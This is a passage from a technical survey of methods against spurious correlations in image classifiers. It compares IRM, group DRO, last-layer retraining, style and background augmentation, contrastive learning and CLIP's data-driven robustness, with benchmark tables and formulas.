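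| Average accuracy, by how settings were chosen | Training environments | Left-out environment | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |
| Best of the nine | 67.2% | 64.7% | 69.4% |

In Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's tests, no algorithm beat ordinary training by as much as one percentage point on average. Ordinary training also beat the best previously published results on four datasets, including PACS, where it scored 85.7% against 84.5%. They attribute its strong results to a larger network, stronger alteration of the training pictures and careful tuning, so some of the gains that earlier papers reported probably came from comparing against a weak baseline.

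When settings were chosen by accuracy in the training environments, most of IRM's one-point average deficit came from a single dataset, DomainNet, where it scored 35.7% and ordinary training scored 41.2%. Over the other six datasets the difference was about 0.2 points. On Colored MNIST, IRM scored 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0%, but when settings were chosen by accuracy in the test environment, IRM led by 70.2% to 58.5%. Colour predicts the label better than shape does in the training environments, so choosing settings by accuracy there favours networks that use colour. IRM could learn to use shape on this dataset, but selecting the network that did so required knowing the test conditions.

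*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) recounts that DomainBed later grew to 14 algorithms and that other benchmarks followed, including WILDS and NICO++. WILDS has ten datasets from practical settings, such as satellite images and tissue slides, and NICO++ has 200,000 pictures. IRM showed no consistent advantage over ordinary training on WILDS either.

### Comparisons with newer networks

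Recent results also show no clear advantage for IRM. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) compares IRM with ordinary training on top of ResNet18, a small image network whose weights were kept fixed. Both scored 62.2% on PACS. On VLCS and OfficeHome, two other DomainBed datasets, IRM scored 74.5% and 56.1%, against 74.3% and 56.5% for ordinary training. In *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), IRM scored 81.1% on PACS, against 83.8% for ordinary training, with most of the loss on sketches.

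*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* also reports a lower score for IRM than for ordinary training on a version of Colored MNIST, 21.3% against 27.2%, although both figures varied by more than ten points between runs. The penalty may have been too weak, because the largest λ in that comparison was 5, and the calculation in the previous section suggests that λ has to exceed about 19 on the original dataset for IRM to favour shape over colour.

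ResNet18 is an old design, and work with larger pretrained networks suggests that the choice of network matters far more than the training rule. In *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025), a plain linear classifier trained on pooled data averages 98.6% accuracy on PACS with features from the largest CLIP model tested, and 96.1% with features from DINOv2, a large network trained on pictures without captions. Both figures are more than ten points above DomainBed's 85.7%. Giving the classifier information about the environment helped smaller networks but hardly changed the results for the largest.

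These scores may overstate how well the networks handle unfamiliar styles, because CLIP was trained on web data that probably included many sketches and cartoons. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) makes the broader criticism that DomainBed's rules don't properly account for what a network learned before the test.

Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) investigated this in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, using a CLIP model on five DomainBed datasets. They tested CORAL, a method related to IRM that makes feature statistics match across environments, but they did not test IRM itself.

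| | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| CLIP with no further training | 71.5% |
| Ordinary training | 65.5% |
| CORAL | 65.0% |
| CLIPood, which keeps the network close to its original weights | 78.1% |
| Training that includes the test environment | 86.8% |

Ordinary training made the model worse, and matching the features did not help. The best method preserved what CLIP had learned in pretraining. Teterwak and colleagues then divided the test pictures by how well the original CLIP model matched each picture to its label. CLIPood scored 84.7% on the well-matched pictures and 57.1% on the poorly matched ones. They conclude that current methods mostly rely on pretraining and learn few new features that carry over to new environments.

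### Where IRM does better

One fair defence of IRM is that most of these benchmarks don't contain the problem it was meant to solve. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz acknowledge that in every DomainBed dataset except Colored MNIST, the environment changes how the pictures look but probably not how they relate to their labels. In the terms used earlier, a move from photographs to sketches is mostly diversity shift, while IRM targets correlation shift.

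When a feature's link to the label does vary between the training environments, IRM can do much better, and Choe and colleagues found that its accuracy rises with the variation. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, recently tested this more broadly on text. They used book reviews, news articles and film plots, and gave each dataset a misleading feature in three different ways:

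- The label determined the feature. They inserted a word that matched the label in 70% of texts in one training environment, 90% in the other and none at test.
- A hidden third factor influenced both the feature and the label.
- They selected texts so that a feature and the label went together more often than they otherwise would.

IRM beat ordinary training in all nine combinations when the link reversed at test time, by between 6.9 and 58.1 percentage points. It lost by between 2.2 and 11.7 points when the link stayed as it was in training, because it had given up a feature that still worked. Grunenwald and colleagues trained only a linear classifier on a frozen language model, so the results don't show what IRM does when the whole network is trained. They also knew what the misleading feature was and built the environments around it. In earlier work they review, IRM helped little on a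 language task when the environments were natural genres of text, and helped more when researchers had designed the environments to differ in a known bias.

A theoretical reply comes from Ahuja, in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, which compares how much data the two rules need. When a hidden factor influences both style and label, the sufficient numbers of examples are

(8L²/ν²)·log(2|H|/δ) for ordinary training and

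(16L′⁴/ε²)·log(2|H|/δ) for IRM.

Here |H| is the number of possible feature extractors, δ is the accepted chance of failure, ν and ε are error tolerances, and L and L′ are bounds on the loss and its slope. Both numbers grow with the logarithm of |H|, so IRM doesn't need vastly more data. But only IRM learns a rule that works in new environments. The same is true when the label influences the style, as in Colored MNIST.

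Ahuja finds that invariant risk minimization and ordinary training both succeed when environments differ only in which examples were selected. This seems to conflict with Grunenwald and colleagues' results, where ordinary training did worse under selection too. The results probably differ because content determines the label exactly in Ahuja's version, so a flexible enough model with enough data can reach zero loss using content alone. A book review doesn't determine exactly how many readers will find it helpful, so style can still lower the loss.

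Equal scores also don't show that ordinary training is sound, because both methods can fail together. On the camera-trap pictures in DomainBed, ordinary training scored 47.2% and IRM 47.9%. Average scores can also hide failures. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) separates the three environments of Colored MNIST and finds that standard methods do well on the two where colour has its usual meaning and badly on the one where that meaning is reversed.

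### The right features with the wrong weights

IRM assumes that ordinary training learns the wrong features. There is good evidence that it often learns the right ones as well and then weights them badly. Kirichenko and colleagues demonstrated this in 2022 with a simple method, *last-layer retraining*:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way.
2. Freeze everything except the last layer, which is a linear classifier on the network's features.
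3. Collect a small set of pictures with equal numbers for every combination of label and style.
4. Train a new last layer on that set.

On Waterbirds, ordinary training scored 60.0% in the worst group in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments. Retraining only the last layer scores 91.3% in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) and 92.3% in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026). That layer is a linear classifier, which can't create information that the features lack, so the frozen network's features must already have distinguished the birds on either background. *HSFM* (2026) also concludes that the failure often lies in the decision rule and not in the features. Simulations by LaBonte and Muthukumar, in which some neurons responded to content and others to style, fit this conclusion.

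If ordinary training already encodes the content, a method for learning better features has little to add, which probably explains much of the parity between IRM and ordinary training. The model lacks information about which of its features to rely on, and environments that differ only in visual style don't provide it.

The networks in these experiments were first trained on ImageNet, which has many kinds of bird, so the useful features may have come from there and not from Waterbirds. Last-layer retraining also needs examples of the rare combinations, because nobody can assemble a balanced set if every waterbird in the data is on water.

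### What each method must be told

Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, is the method Sagawa and colleagues were testing when they introduced Waterbirds. It minimizes the loss in whichever group is currently worst:

minimize max_g R_g(θ) over θ,

where R_g is the average loss in group g and θ stands for the network's weights. In practice, each group has an importance q_g. At every step, training multiplies q_g by e^(η·R_g), rescales the importances so that they add up to 1, and then adjusts the network to reduce Σ q_g·R_g. With η = 0.01, a group whose loss stays one unit above another's gains about 1% in relative importance per step, or a factor of 2.7 after 100 steps. Even a group as small as the waterbirds on land can come to dominate the training.

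This works only while the network still gets the rare pictures wrong. Once it has memorised them, their loss is close to zero and their importance stops growing. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined group DRO with strong limits on the size of the weights or with early stopping. In the comparison where last-layer retraining reached 92.3% accuracy in the worst group, group DRO reached 91.6%.

Those two scores are far above anything ordinary training achieves on Waterbirds, but the methods reach them by using information ordinary training doesn't have. Group DRO needs a background label for every training picture. DomainBed also tested group DRO, but with only the environments as groups, and it averaged 65.5%, slightly below ordinary training.

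Other methods try to identify the troublesome examples automatically. One, called JTT, trains an ordinary network, then trains a second one with more weight on the pictures the first got wrong. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* also starts from an ordinary network. It searches for the split of the training data into two environments that maximises that network's IRM penalty, then applies an invariant training rule to those environments. If the first network relies on the ground, the search tends to separate animals on their usual ground from animals on the other kind.

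| Method | Needed for every training picture | Needed for a smaller set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Label | Label |
| IRM | Label and environment | Label, ideally under test conditions |
| Group DRO | Label and style | Label and style |
| Last-layer retraining | Label | Label and style, with every combination present |
| JTT and environment inference | Label | Label and style |

Neither method uses style labels in training, but *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) classes both as still needing group labels for validation, the step in which a user chooses the settings (last row). Both also need the first network's mistakes to come from relying on style. If it relies mainly on content, the pictures it gets wrong may be blurred or mislabelled, and the search for environments may then divide the pictures in a way that makes content look like the unstable feature.

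## Can altering the style of training images remove the dependence?

The remedies described so far change the training rule or the last layer. Another approach is to change the training pictures. If a program pastes every animal onto a randomly chosen background and keeps the label, the background no longer predicts the animal. This is a form of *augmentation*, which means making extra training examples by altering existing ones without changing their labels.

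Suppose the ground matches the label in a share p of the pictures, and the program gives a share q of them a random ground, with grass and sand equally likely. The ground then matches the label in a share

p′ = (1 − q)·p + q/2.

If p is 95% and half the pictures get a random background, the share whose background matches the label falls to 72.5%. If all of them do, it falls to 50%, and a rule that uses only the background does no better than guessing. The last two columns of the table apply the formulas for statistical skew to the four-point dataset.

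| Pictures given a random ground | Ground matches label | First training step for style, relative to content | Level at which the style weight settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 0.90 | 1.47 |
| 50% | 72.5% | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| 90% | 54.5% | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 100% | 50% | 0 | 0 |

Altering pictures should also reduce geometric skew, which duplicating the rare pictures can't do. With half the backgrounds randomized, about 275 of the 1,000 pictures are exceptions instead of 50, and they show many different animals, so they are harder to fit separately. If every animal eventually appears on both backgrounds during training, fitting the exceptions is as hard as fitting the whole training set. The ratio r in Nagarajan and colleagues' theorem is then 1, and the upper bound on the style weight is zero.

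The method doesn't need any exceptions in the original images. If every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand, randomly assigning grass or sand to half the images still lowers the share in which the ground matches the animal from 100% to 75%. This assumes that the alteration replaces the cue the network uses and leaves the animal recognisable. Real alterations vary widely in how well they do this.

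### Random textures and borrowed paintings

Colour and texture are easiest to randomize in a simulator, where they are settings. In *Style Augmentation*, Jackson, Atapour-Abarghouei and colleagues describe two earlier experiments with simulated training images. Tobin and colleagues trained an object detector on virtual scenes with random colours, textures and lighting, and it worked in the real world even though the scenes looked unrealistic. Atapour-Abarghouei and Breckon trained a model on highly photorealistic scenes, but it did poorly on real photographs until they restyled the photographs to look like the simulation. The experiments differed in other ways, but they suggest that variety in training images can matter more than realism.

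Researchers can change the style of training photographs with style transfer. Geirhos and colleagues used it to make Stylized-ImageNet, a version of ImageNet in which each picture has the surface patterns of a painting chosen at random from 79,434. A ResNet-50 trained on it had a shape bias of 81% on the cue-conflict test, compared with 22% when trained on ordinary ImageNet. The training and test pictures were made with different style-transfer techniques, so the network could not have scored well just by adapting to one technique.

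To check that the repainting had removed local texture as a cue, they trained networks that use only small patches of a picture and cannot relate distant patches to each other. With patches of 9 × 9 pixels, the network's top five guesses included the right label for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet pictures but only 10.0% of the repainted ones.

| ResNet-50 trained on | Accuracy on ImageNet | Object detection score |
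|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.1% | 70.7 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 60.2% | 70.6 |
| Both | 74.6% | 74.0 |
| Both, then ImageNet again | 76.7% | 75.1 |

Training only on repainted pictures lowered accuracy on ordinary ones by 16 points. Some loss is expected, because texture is good evidence of an object's class in ImageNet but useless in the repainted set. Training on both sets, which weakens the link between texture and class without removing it, avoided most of the loss.

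Jackson and colleagues turned repainting into an alteration that a program can apply during training. Their style-transfer network takes a picture and a list of 100 numbers that describes a style. Instead of computing the list from a painting, they draw it at random from a distribution fitted to the same kind of paintings:

z = α·(random style) + (1 − α)·(the picture's own style).

The parameter α controls the amount of style change, from almost none at α = 0 to a completely new style at α = 1. In a search on a small dataset, α = 0.5 worked best, with two unaltered pictures for every restyled one.

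Their main test used photographs of 31 kinds of office object from three sources: Amazon product listings, a digital camera and a webcam. They trained on two sources and tested on the third. The table gives accuracies for InceptionV3, one of the four networks they tried. The standard alterations are a mix of seven types, including flips, small rotations and colour changes.

| Tested on | No alterations | Standard alterations | Repainting | Both |
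|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital camera | 78.9% | 89.0% | 88.2% | 95.2% |
| Webcam | 69.5% | 73.3% | 76.7% | 88.4% |
| Amazon | 18.3% | 16.0% | 25.4% | 28.6% |

The combination did best for all four networks on all three tests. Repainting alone was less reliable and slightly lowered the accuracy of VGG16, an older network, on two of the tests. In a separate comparison on InceptionV3, however, it beat simple random colour changes by 3 to 4 points. Jackson and colleagues found that repainting reduced accuracy on ImageNet itself, as Geirhos and colleagues' fully repainted training set had done.

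The benefit was smaller for a network trained to judge distances from 65,000 video-game images and tested on real road scenes. Altering the style of the training images reduced its relative error from 0.280 to 0.256, compared with 0.266 for standard alterations.

### Learned variation and swapped backgrounds

Restyling photos with paintings gives them looks that no camera would record. A network can learn more realistic changes from examples, such as the difference between one hospital's tissue slides and another's. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, calls such networks models of natural variation. For tissue slides, satellite images and the PACS pictures, Robey trained them on the training environments to redraw a picture from one environment in the style of another. In a road-safety example from Ouattara, Duthon and colleagues (2026), *Stylistic-STORM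 (ST-STORM)*, a style-transfer network adds rain, snow or fog to real street scenes. Because these networks learn from examples, they can't add a kind of weather that no training picture shows.

Repainting a cow on grass also leaves it in a field. The colours and textures change, but the layout of the scene doesn't. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, replace the whole background instead:

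1. Mark which squares of a coarse grid contain the object, in a few hundred pictures.
2. Train a small network to do the same for the rest of the training set.
3. Cut out each object and fill the hole with a generative network, which leaves a complete background.
4. During training, resize, shift and rotate each object and paste it onto the background of another picture.

The program picks a class at random and takes the background from a picture of that class, so nobody has to label the backgrounds. For the Waterbirds dataset, 287 marked pictures were enough. Roder and Schweighofer also removed the rare combinations from the training set, so that every waterbird was on water and every landbird on land. The table shows worst-group accuracy with and without the rare combinations.

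| Method | With rare combinations | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Ordinary training with heavy generic alterations | 74.3% | 15.9% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| Last-layer retraining | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| An earlier method that uses exact outlines of every bird | 85.7% | 79.1% |
| Background swapping | over 92% | 92.2% |

Group DRO and last-layer retraining have nothing to work with once the exceptions are gone, whereas background swapping makes its own.

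Varying the training images helps only if it breaks the particular link that the network is using. The heavy generic alterations (colour changes, blends of two pictures, and patches of one picture pasted into another) varied the data a great deal but more than halved worst-group accuracy when the rare combinations were missing. Roder and Schweighofer suspect that such alterations strengthen the reliance on background, though they didn't test this.

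The Waterbirds result probably overstates how well background swapping works, because the test pictures are cut-and-paste composites like the ones the method makes. Two other datasets don't have this problem. One has computer-generated pictures of four dog breeds in six settings. Across its six tests, the gain in worst-group accuracy over ordinary training ranged from zero to 38 points. On the other, which has synthetic pictures of vehicles, worst-group accuracy rose from 9.5% to 87.2%. In each dataset the background was deliberately linked to the label, which favours a method that changes only backgrounds.

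The quality of the filled-in background mattered little. Filling the hole with the picture's average colour lowered the score by only a few points. Marking too small an area as bird did much more harm than marking one too large, presumably because parts of the original bird stayed in the background and appeared behind birds of the other class.

### Pictures as an infant might see them

In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) alter training images in a fixed order instead of at random. Human infants see blurred, faint and nearly colourless images, and their vision improves over years. Lu and colleagues collected measurements of this development from birth to age 25 and used them to degrade the training images, heavily at first and then less and less. In one version, each pass through the data represents two months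 of life.

The alteration has three parts. Blur imitates poor sharpness of vision. Colour comes in gradually through

picture = (1 − S)·(grey version) + S·(colour version),

where S rises from 0 at birth to 1 in adulthood. For contrast, a program splits each picture into patterns of light and dark at different scales and deletes those weaker than a threshold

T = P·β·(1 − C) / max(t/λ, 1),

where P is the strength of the strongest pattern, C is human contrast sensitivity at age t in months, on a scale from 0 to 1, and β and λ are settings.

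A ResNet-50 trained normally on 1.5 million pictures had a shape bias of 0.34 and an accuracy of 63.0%. The mildest of three infant-vision schedules raised the shape bias to 0.70 and accuracy to 65.0%. The balanced schedule raised the shape bias to 0.83 but lowered accuracy by 4.3 points. The strongest schedule raised the shape bias to 0.90, close to the adult human score of 0.96.

Contrast mattered most. Developing contrast alone gave a shape bias of 0.73 and developing sharpness alone gave 0.41, compared with 0.85 for the full balanced schedule. Shape bias was also lower when Lu and colleagues presented the same levels of degradation in shuffled order, so variety alone doesn't explain the result.

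The dilution calculation doesn't explain it either, because this schedule never separates texture from label. A likely explanation is that the schedule hides fine texture early in training, when a model would otherwise learn this easy feature first. It doesn't hide the grass behind a cow, because large areas of green and beige remain distinguishable under considerable blur.

### What matching altered pictures guarantees

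A network can also learn from altered pictures without labels. The usual method, *contrastive learning*, trains it to produce similar outputs for two altered copies of the same picture and dissimilar outputs for different pictures. Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021) proved in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* that, under certain conditions, this training separates content from style.

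They write a picture as x = f(c, s), where c and s are lists of numbers for content and style, and f is the process that turns them into pixels. An altered copy is x̃ = f(c, s̃), with the same content and a different style. The network g turns each picture into a short list of numbers, and training minimizes

E‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x)).

The first term is the average squared difference between the outputs for the two copies. H is *entropy*, which is highest when the outputs spread evenly over the available range. Without the entropy term, the network could reach a perfect score by giving every picture the same output.

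The theorem states that at the minimum, the output is a reversible function of the content alone. Its main conditions are:

- A picture fully determines its content and style.
- Every combination of content and style has some chance of occurring.
- An alteration never changes the content, and each part of the style changes at least some of the time.
- The output has exactly as many numbers as the content.

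The proof starts from a network that outputs only the content, rescaled so that the outputs spread evenly. Its outputs for the two copies of an image always match, and their entropy is as high as possible, so any other best network must also achieve both. Suppose a network's output were c + 0.1s, where c is content and s is style. An alteration that moves s by 1 would move the output by 0.1, so the two outputs would no longer match. The output therefore can't depend on style, and spreading evenly over all its dimensions prevents it from losing any content.

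Most earlier results of this kind required the factors behind a picture to be independent. This one allows content to influence style, as when cows are usually on grass. Von Kügelgen and colleagues ran simulations with five content numbers and five style numbers, and could recover the content almost perfectly from the output in every setting. They could recover almost none of the style when all ten numbers were independent, some when the numbers within each group were related, and much of it when style also depended on content. The last result is expected if content helps to predict style.

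"Content" in this theorem means whatever the alterations leave unchanged, which may not be what a task needs. Cropping and colour changes don't turn grass into sand, so if those are the only alterations, the type of ground counts as content and the theorem predicts that the network will keep it.

Alterations usually fail to meet the condition that they change only the intended factors. To test this, von Kügelgen and colleagues rendered seven kinds of 3D object from known settings for position, rotation and colour. They compared changing a setting before rendering with making a similar change to the finished image. The table shows how often a simple classifier correctly identified the object from the network's output.

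| What differed between the two copies | Setting changed before rendering | Finished picture altered |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 100% | 42% |
| Position (small crops of the finished picture) | 100% | 14% |
| Rotation | 100% | 33% |

Guessing among seven kinds of object would give 14% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 100% when von Kügelgen and colleagues combined the small crops with colour distortion, so the crops must have kept enough of the object to identify it. With crops alone, the output contained the background colour almost perfectly and hardly anything else. The two copies shared a background colour, so the network could match them by that colour without learning much about the object. This resembles the simplicity bias described earlier. It also means that training did not reach the theorem's minimum, which requires the output to keep all the content.

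The condition on the size of the output also routinely fails, since nobody knows how many numbers it takes to describe the content of a photograph. *Self-Supervised Disentanglement by Leveraging Structure in Data Augmentations* (Eastwood, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2023) showed that a network with spare outputs fills them with style, because that increases the entropy. Giving more weight to the matching term can remedy this. On simple coloured shapes, style remained largely recoverable under weak alterations, with a score of 0.75 out of 1. Increasing the weight until the copies matched almost exactly reduced the score to 0.08.

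### Removing style from a trained network

Since contrastive training rarely achieves invariance to style in practice, Ngweta and colleagues use altered pictures to correct a network that has already finished training. Their method, PISCO, assumes that the network's features are a linear mixture of content and style. It has four steps:

1. Run the original pictures and their altered copies through the network and record the features of each.
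2. For each style, find the direction in the features that best separates altered pictures from originals.
3. Find a set of directions along which the pictures differ a lot from one another but the alterations cause little movement.
4. Discard the style directions from step 2 and train a linear classifier on the directions from step 3.

Step 3 scores each direction by

(variation among pictures) − λ·(movement caused by the alterations).

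Suppose one direction has a variation of 4 and a movement of 3, and another has a variation of 2 and a movement of 0.1. With λ = 0, the first scores higher. With λ = 1, the second scores higher, because 2 − 0.1 = 1.9 and 4 − 3 = 1. A large λ removes style more thoroughly but can also remove useful information.

Ngweta and colleagues tested this on small photographs in ten classes, using features from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. They trained a classifier on unaltered photographs and tested it on altered ones.

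| Test pictures | Original features | PISCO, λ = 1 | PISCO, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated | 67.8% | 73.7% | 73.3% |
| Changed contrast | 62.5% | 68.3% | 74.4% |
| Changed saturation | 69.9% | 75.8% | 74.5% |
| Blurred | 81.7% | 81.7% | 79.3% |
| Unaltered | 87.3% | 87.0% | 84.4% |

PISCO also improved accuracy when an alteration was linked to the label in training and the link was reversed at test time. Features from contrastive learning were already robust to most of these alterations, and PISCO with λ = 1 made little difference to their accuracy in the test on altered images.

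On ImageNet, the method was fitted to two artistic styles, a sketch of a dog and a dog in the manner of Picasso, and also tested on two related styles not used in the fitting. A ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 47.8% to 51.8% on one new style and from 47.4% to 51.4% on the other, about as much as on the fitted styles. But accuracy on unaltered pictures was about 75%, so most of the loss remained. Some of it may be unavoidable, because heavy repainting can hide the object. The rest suggests that much of a network's dependence on style does not lie in a few directions that can be deleted.

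### Styles that nobody simulates

All these methods cover only the styles someone thought to simulate. A model trained with swapped backgrounds can still rely on a camera fault, and one trained on repainted images can still rely on a bird feeder, because repainting keeps its shape. Choosing the right alteration is usually much less work than labelling the style in every picture, as group DRO requires, but both require knowing which style the model depends on.

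Style transfer doesn't fully avoid this choice. Jackson and colleagues point out that their repainting network learned from VGG, an older image classifier, which parts of an image to preserve. Repainting therefore reproduces VGG's distinction between content and style, including any mistakes in it.

Some evidence suggests that varied training styles can also make a network more robust to styles that were not simulated, though nobody can tell in advance which ones. The network that Geirhos and colleagues trained on repainted pictures performed better than an ordinary one on images with noise, altered contrast and several other distortions absent from its training. It did worse on blurred pictures, perhaps because paintings contain a lot of fine detail. Lu and colleagues' network, whose training included blur, also performed much better than an ordinary one on images with noise, rain and snow.

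### Better accuracy without shape

Repainting training images may make a network more robust without making it recognise objects by shape. Lu and colleagues tested this with pictures in which the parts of a scene together form the outline of an object. An ordinary ResNet-50 identified the hidden shape in 8.7% of them. One trained on repainted pictures identified it in only 14.3%, despite its high shape bias, and its internal representations still grouped the pictures by scene. The network with the strongest infant-vision schedule did much better, at 36.2%, but still missed most of the shapes.

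The object-detection scores support the same conclusion. Training only on repainted pictures raised the shape bias to 81% but barely changed the detection score (70.6 against 70.7). The score improved only when the training set also included the original pictures. Geirhos and colleagues attribute the improvement to shape bias, but greater variety in the training data would explain it at least as well.

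Repainting clearly removes one shortcut, since the networks limited to small patches failed on the repainted pictures. But a network may be able to recognise objects in those pictures from medium-sized parts, without using the overall outline. Whether it uses parts or the outline may not matter to someone who only wants a classifier to stop confusing cows with camels. It matters more for predicting which new pictures will cause errors.

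### Style that a later task needs

A network that has learned to disregard colour does worse at identifying flowers. People often train one large network and reuse it for many tasks, so whoever chooses the alterations may not know what those tasks will need. Eastwood and colleagues write that "one task's style may be another's content", and propose keeping style but separating it from content.

Their method gives the network several outputs and trains each on a different kind of pair. Suppose the alterations are colour changes and rotations. The content output has to match for two copies of an image that differ in both. The colour output has to match for two copies that share the same colour change but differ in rotation. It could also do this by encoding content, so an entropy term over all the outputs together discourages it from repeating the content output. Eastwood and colleagues proved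 that this method recovers each style separately if, among other conditions, the alterations make the styles independent of the content. They concede that this condition fails in arguably the most realistic case, where style depends on content and an alteration only partly changes the style.

The results on ImageNet were mixed. Networks of this kind usually end in a small module that people discard after training. With features taken after that module, the method improved average performance on 13 other tasks, although the version trained from scratch lost accuracy on ImageNet. People normally take features from before the module, and there, training from scratch with the method reduced performance on the other tasks, while adding it to a finished network helped very little.

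Weather recognition is a stronger example, because the network has to detect rain streaks, fog and reflections. Ouattara and colleagues built a network with two branches. The content branch learns to give the same output for a picture and its restyled copy, while the style branch learns to predict hidden parts of a description of the picture's appearance. They trained simple classifiers on each branch to recognise weather conditions, using 10% of the labelled data. The style branch scored 97% on F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, and the content branch scored 90%. MoCo-v3, a contrastive network trained to disregard changes in appearance, scored 91%.

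As the 90% figure shows, the content branch still held most of the information about the weather after training meant to make it insensitive to appearance. Such training can therefore fail to remove a nuisance, but reusing a supposedly invariant network may also lose less useful information than the objection suggests.

A model that keeps style information can still learn to depend on it. Ouattara and colleagues describe a component that learns how much to rely on each branch for a given task. If that task's training pictures show cows on grass and camels on sand, the model can learn through ordinary training to use the ground again.

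## Does collecting more varied images from the web remove it?

Most of the remedies so far need someone to name the style, keep the environments apart or program the alterations. Another approach is to collect so many images that the training set contains every object in every style. The web has photographs of cows on beaches, as well as paintings, cartoons and sketches of cows. If a model trained on enough such images, style might stop predicting the label, and nobody would have to specify what counts as style.

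The usual test case is CLIP, introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) and trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the web. One network turns a picture into a list of numbers, and another does the same for text. Training makes each picture's list similar to its own caption's list and different from the lists of other captions. To classify a picture, a user writes a caption for every possible label, such as "a photo of a cow", and picks the label whose caption has the list most similar to the picture's.

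### More pictures or more combinations

"More data" can mean two things. A collector with the first 1,000 cow and camel pictures could add 9,000 more in the same proportions, or add only 900, all of them cows on sand or camels on grass.

| | Usual ground | Unusual ground | Ground matches label | Level at which the style weight settles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original set | 950 | 50 | 95% | 1.47 |
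| 9,000 more, same proportions | 9,500 | 500 | 95% | 1.47 |
| 900 more, all on unusual ground | 950 | 950 | 50% | 0 |

The first collector adds more images with the same correlation, while the second breaks the correlation by adding variety within each class. The last column uses the formula for statistical skew, which depends on the share of exceptions, not their number. Geometric skew may not shrink with volume either. If the norm needed to fit a dataset grows as a power of its size, fitting 5% of the pictures takes the same fraction of the total norm in a large set as in a small one. Lopez-Paz argues more generally that more data from the same distribution may only reinforce a bias.

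Collecting more images does help against memorisation. In the rough arithmetic given earlier, memorising 10 exceptions required a weight norm of 0.2, compared with 1 for using content alone. By the same formula, memorising 500 would require a norm of about 1.4, which is more than using content requires.

Web collections usually gain volume and variety together, so finding out which one matters takes controlled experiments.

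### Where CLIP's robustness comes from

Researchers built a second ImageNet test set by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. Most networks trained on ImageNet score about 12 percentage points lower on it than on the original, while CLIP models lose about 6. CLIP also loses less on sketches, artworks and household objects photographed at odd angles.

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, looked for the cause. More accurate networks tend to do better on every test set, so they used a measure that allows for this:

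effective robustness = acc₂ − β(acc₁).

Here acc₁ is a model's accuracy on ImageNet, acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted test set, and β(acc₁) is the typical shifted-set accuracy of ImageNet-trained networks with the same acc₁. If ImageNet-trained networks that score 75% on ImageNet typically score 63% on the shifted set, a model that scores 75% on ImageNet and 69% on the shifted set has an effective robustness of 6 points.

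They considered five explanations:

- **The number of pictures.** Earlier studies had found that training on a random subset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged.
- **The captions.** Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet pictures. They trained one network on the text and another on the ordinary labels. The two were about equally robust, and neither came close to CLIP.
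- **The captions used at test time.** More than a hundred variations changed accuracy, sometimes a lot, but did not explain the robustness.
- **The contrastive loss.** Networks trained on ImageNet with several contrastive methods had little or no effective robustness.
- **The choice of pictures.** Networks trained on 15 million Flickr pictures were more robust than networks trained on ImageNet, with or without a language model. CLIP training gave 37.9% on ImageNet and an average of 19.9% on the shifted sets. A network trained first on the pictures alone, and then on labels found by searching the captions for class names, scored 35.7% and 18.8%.

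Fang and colleagues conclude that the robustness comes from a more diverse set of training pictures, and that captions help mainly by making such a set easier to collect. The experiments strongly support the claim that the choice of pictures matters, but they don't show that diversity is the reason, because nobody measured diversity or varied it separately.

Adapting a model to one dataset can reduce the robustness it gained from varied web images. The original CLIP paper also fitted a classifier to CLIP's features using 16 ImageNet pictures per class. This classifier matched the unadapted model on ImageNet but was less robust on the shifted sets.

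### Taking a whole style away

CLIP might recognise a sketch of a dog because varied photographs taught it what dogs look like, or because it trained on many sketches of dogs. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) tested the second possibility by removing training pictures that closely resembled the test pictures. Accuracy fell by only 11% of its previous value on sketches and 6% on a mixture of artworks and other depictions, which seemed to favour the first explanation.

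But *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) found that at least 6.4% of the remaining pictures, more than 10 million, were still renditions (sketches, paintings, clip art and the like). A model could have learned what sketches look like from those.

They therefore removed the whole style from the training data. They labelled 19,000 web pictures by hand, trained classifiers to tell photographs from renditions, and kept 57 million pictures that were almost certainly photographs. They also cleaned the test sets, several of which mixed photographs and renditions. Then they trained CLIP models from scratch on training sets of equal size.

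| 57 million training pictures | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample from the web | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| About 44 million photographs and 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

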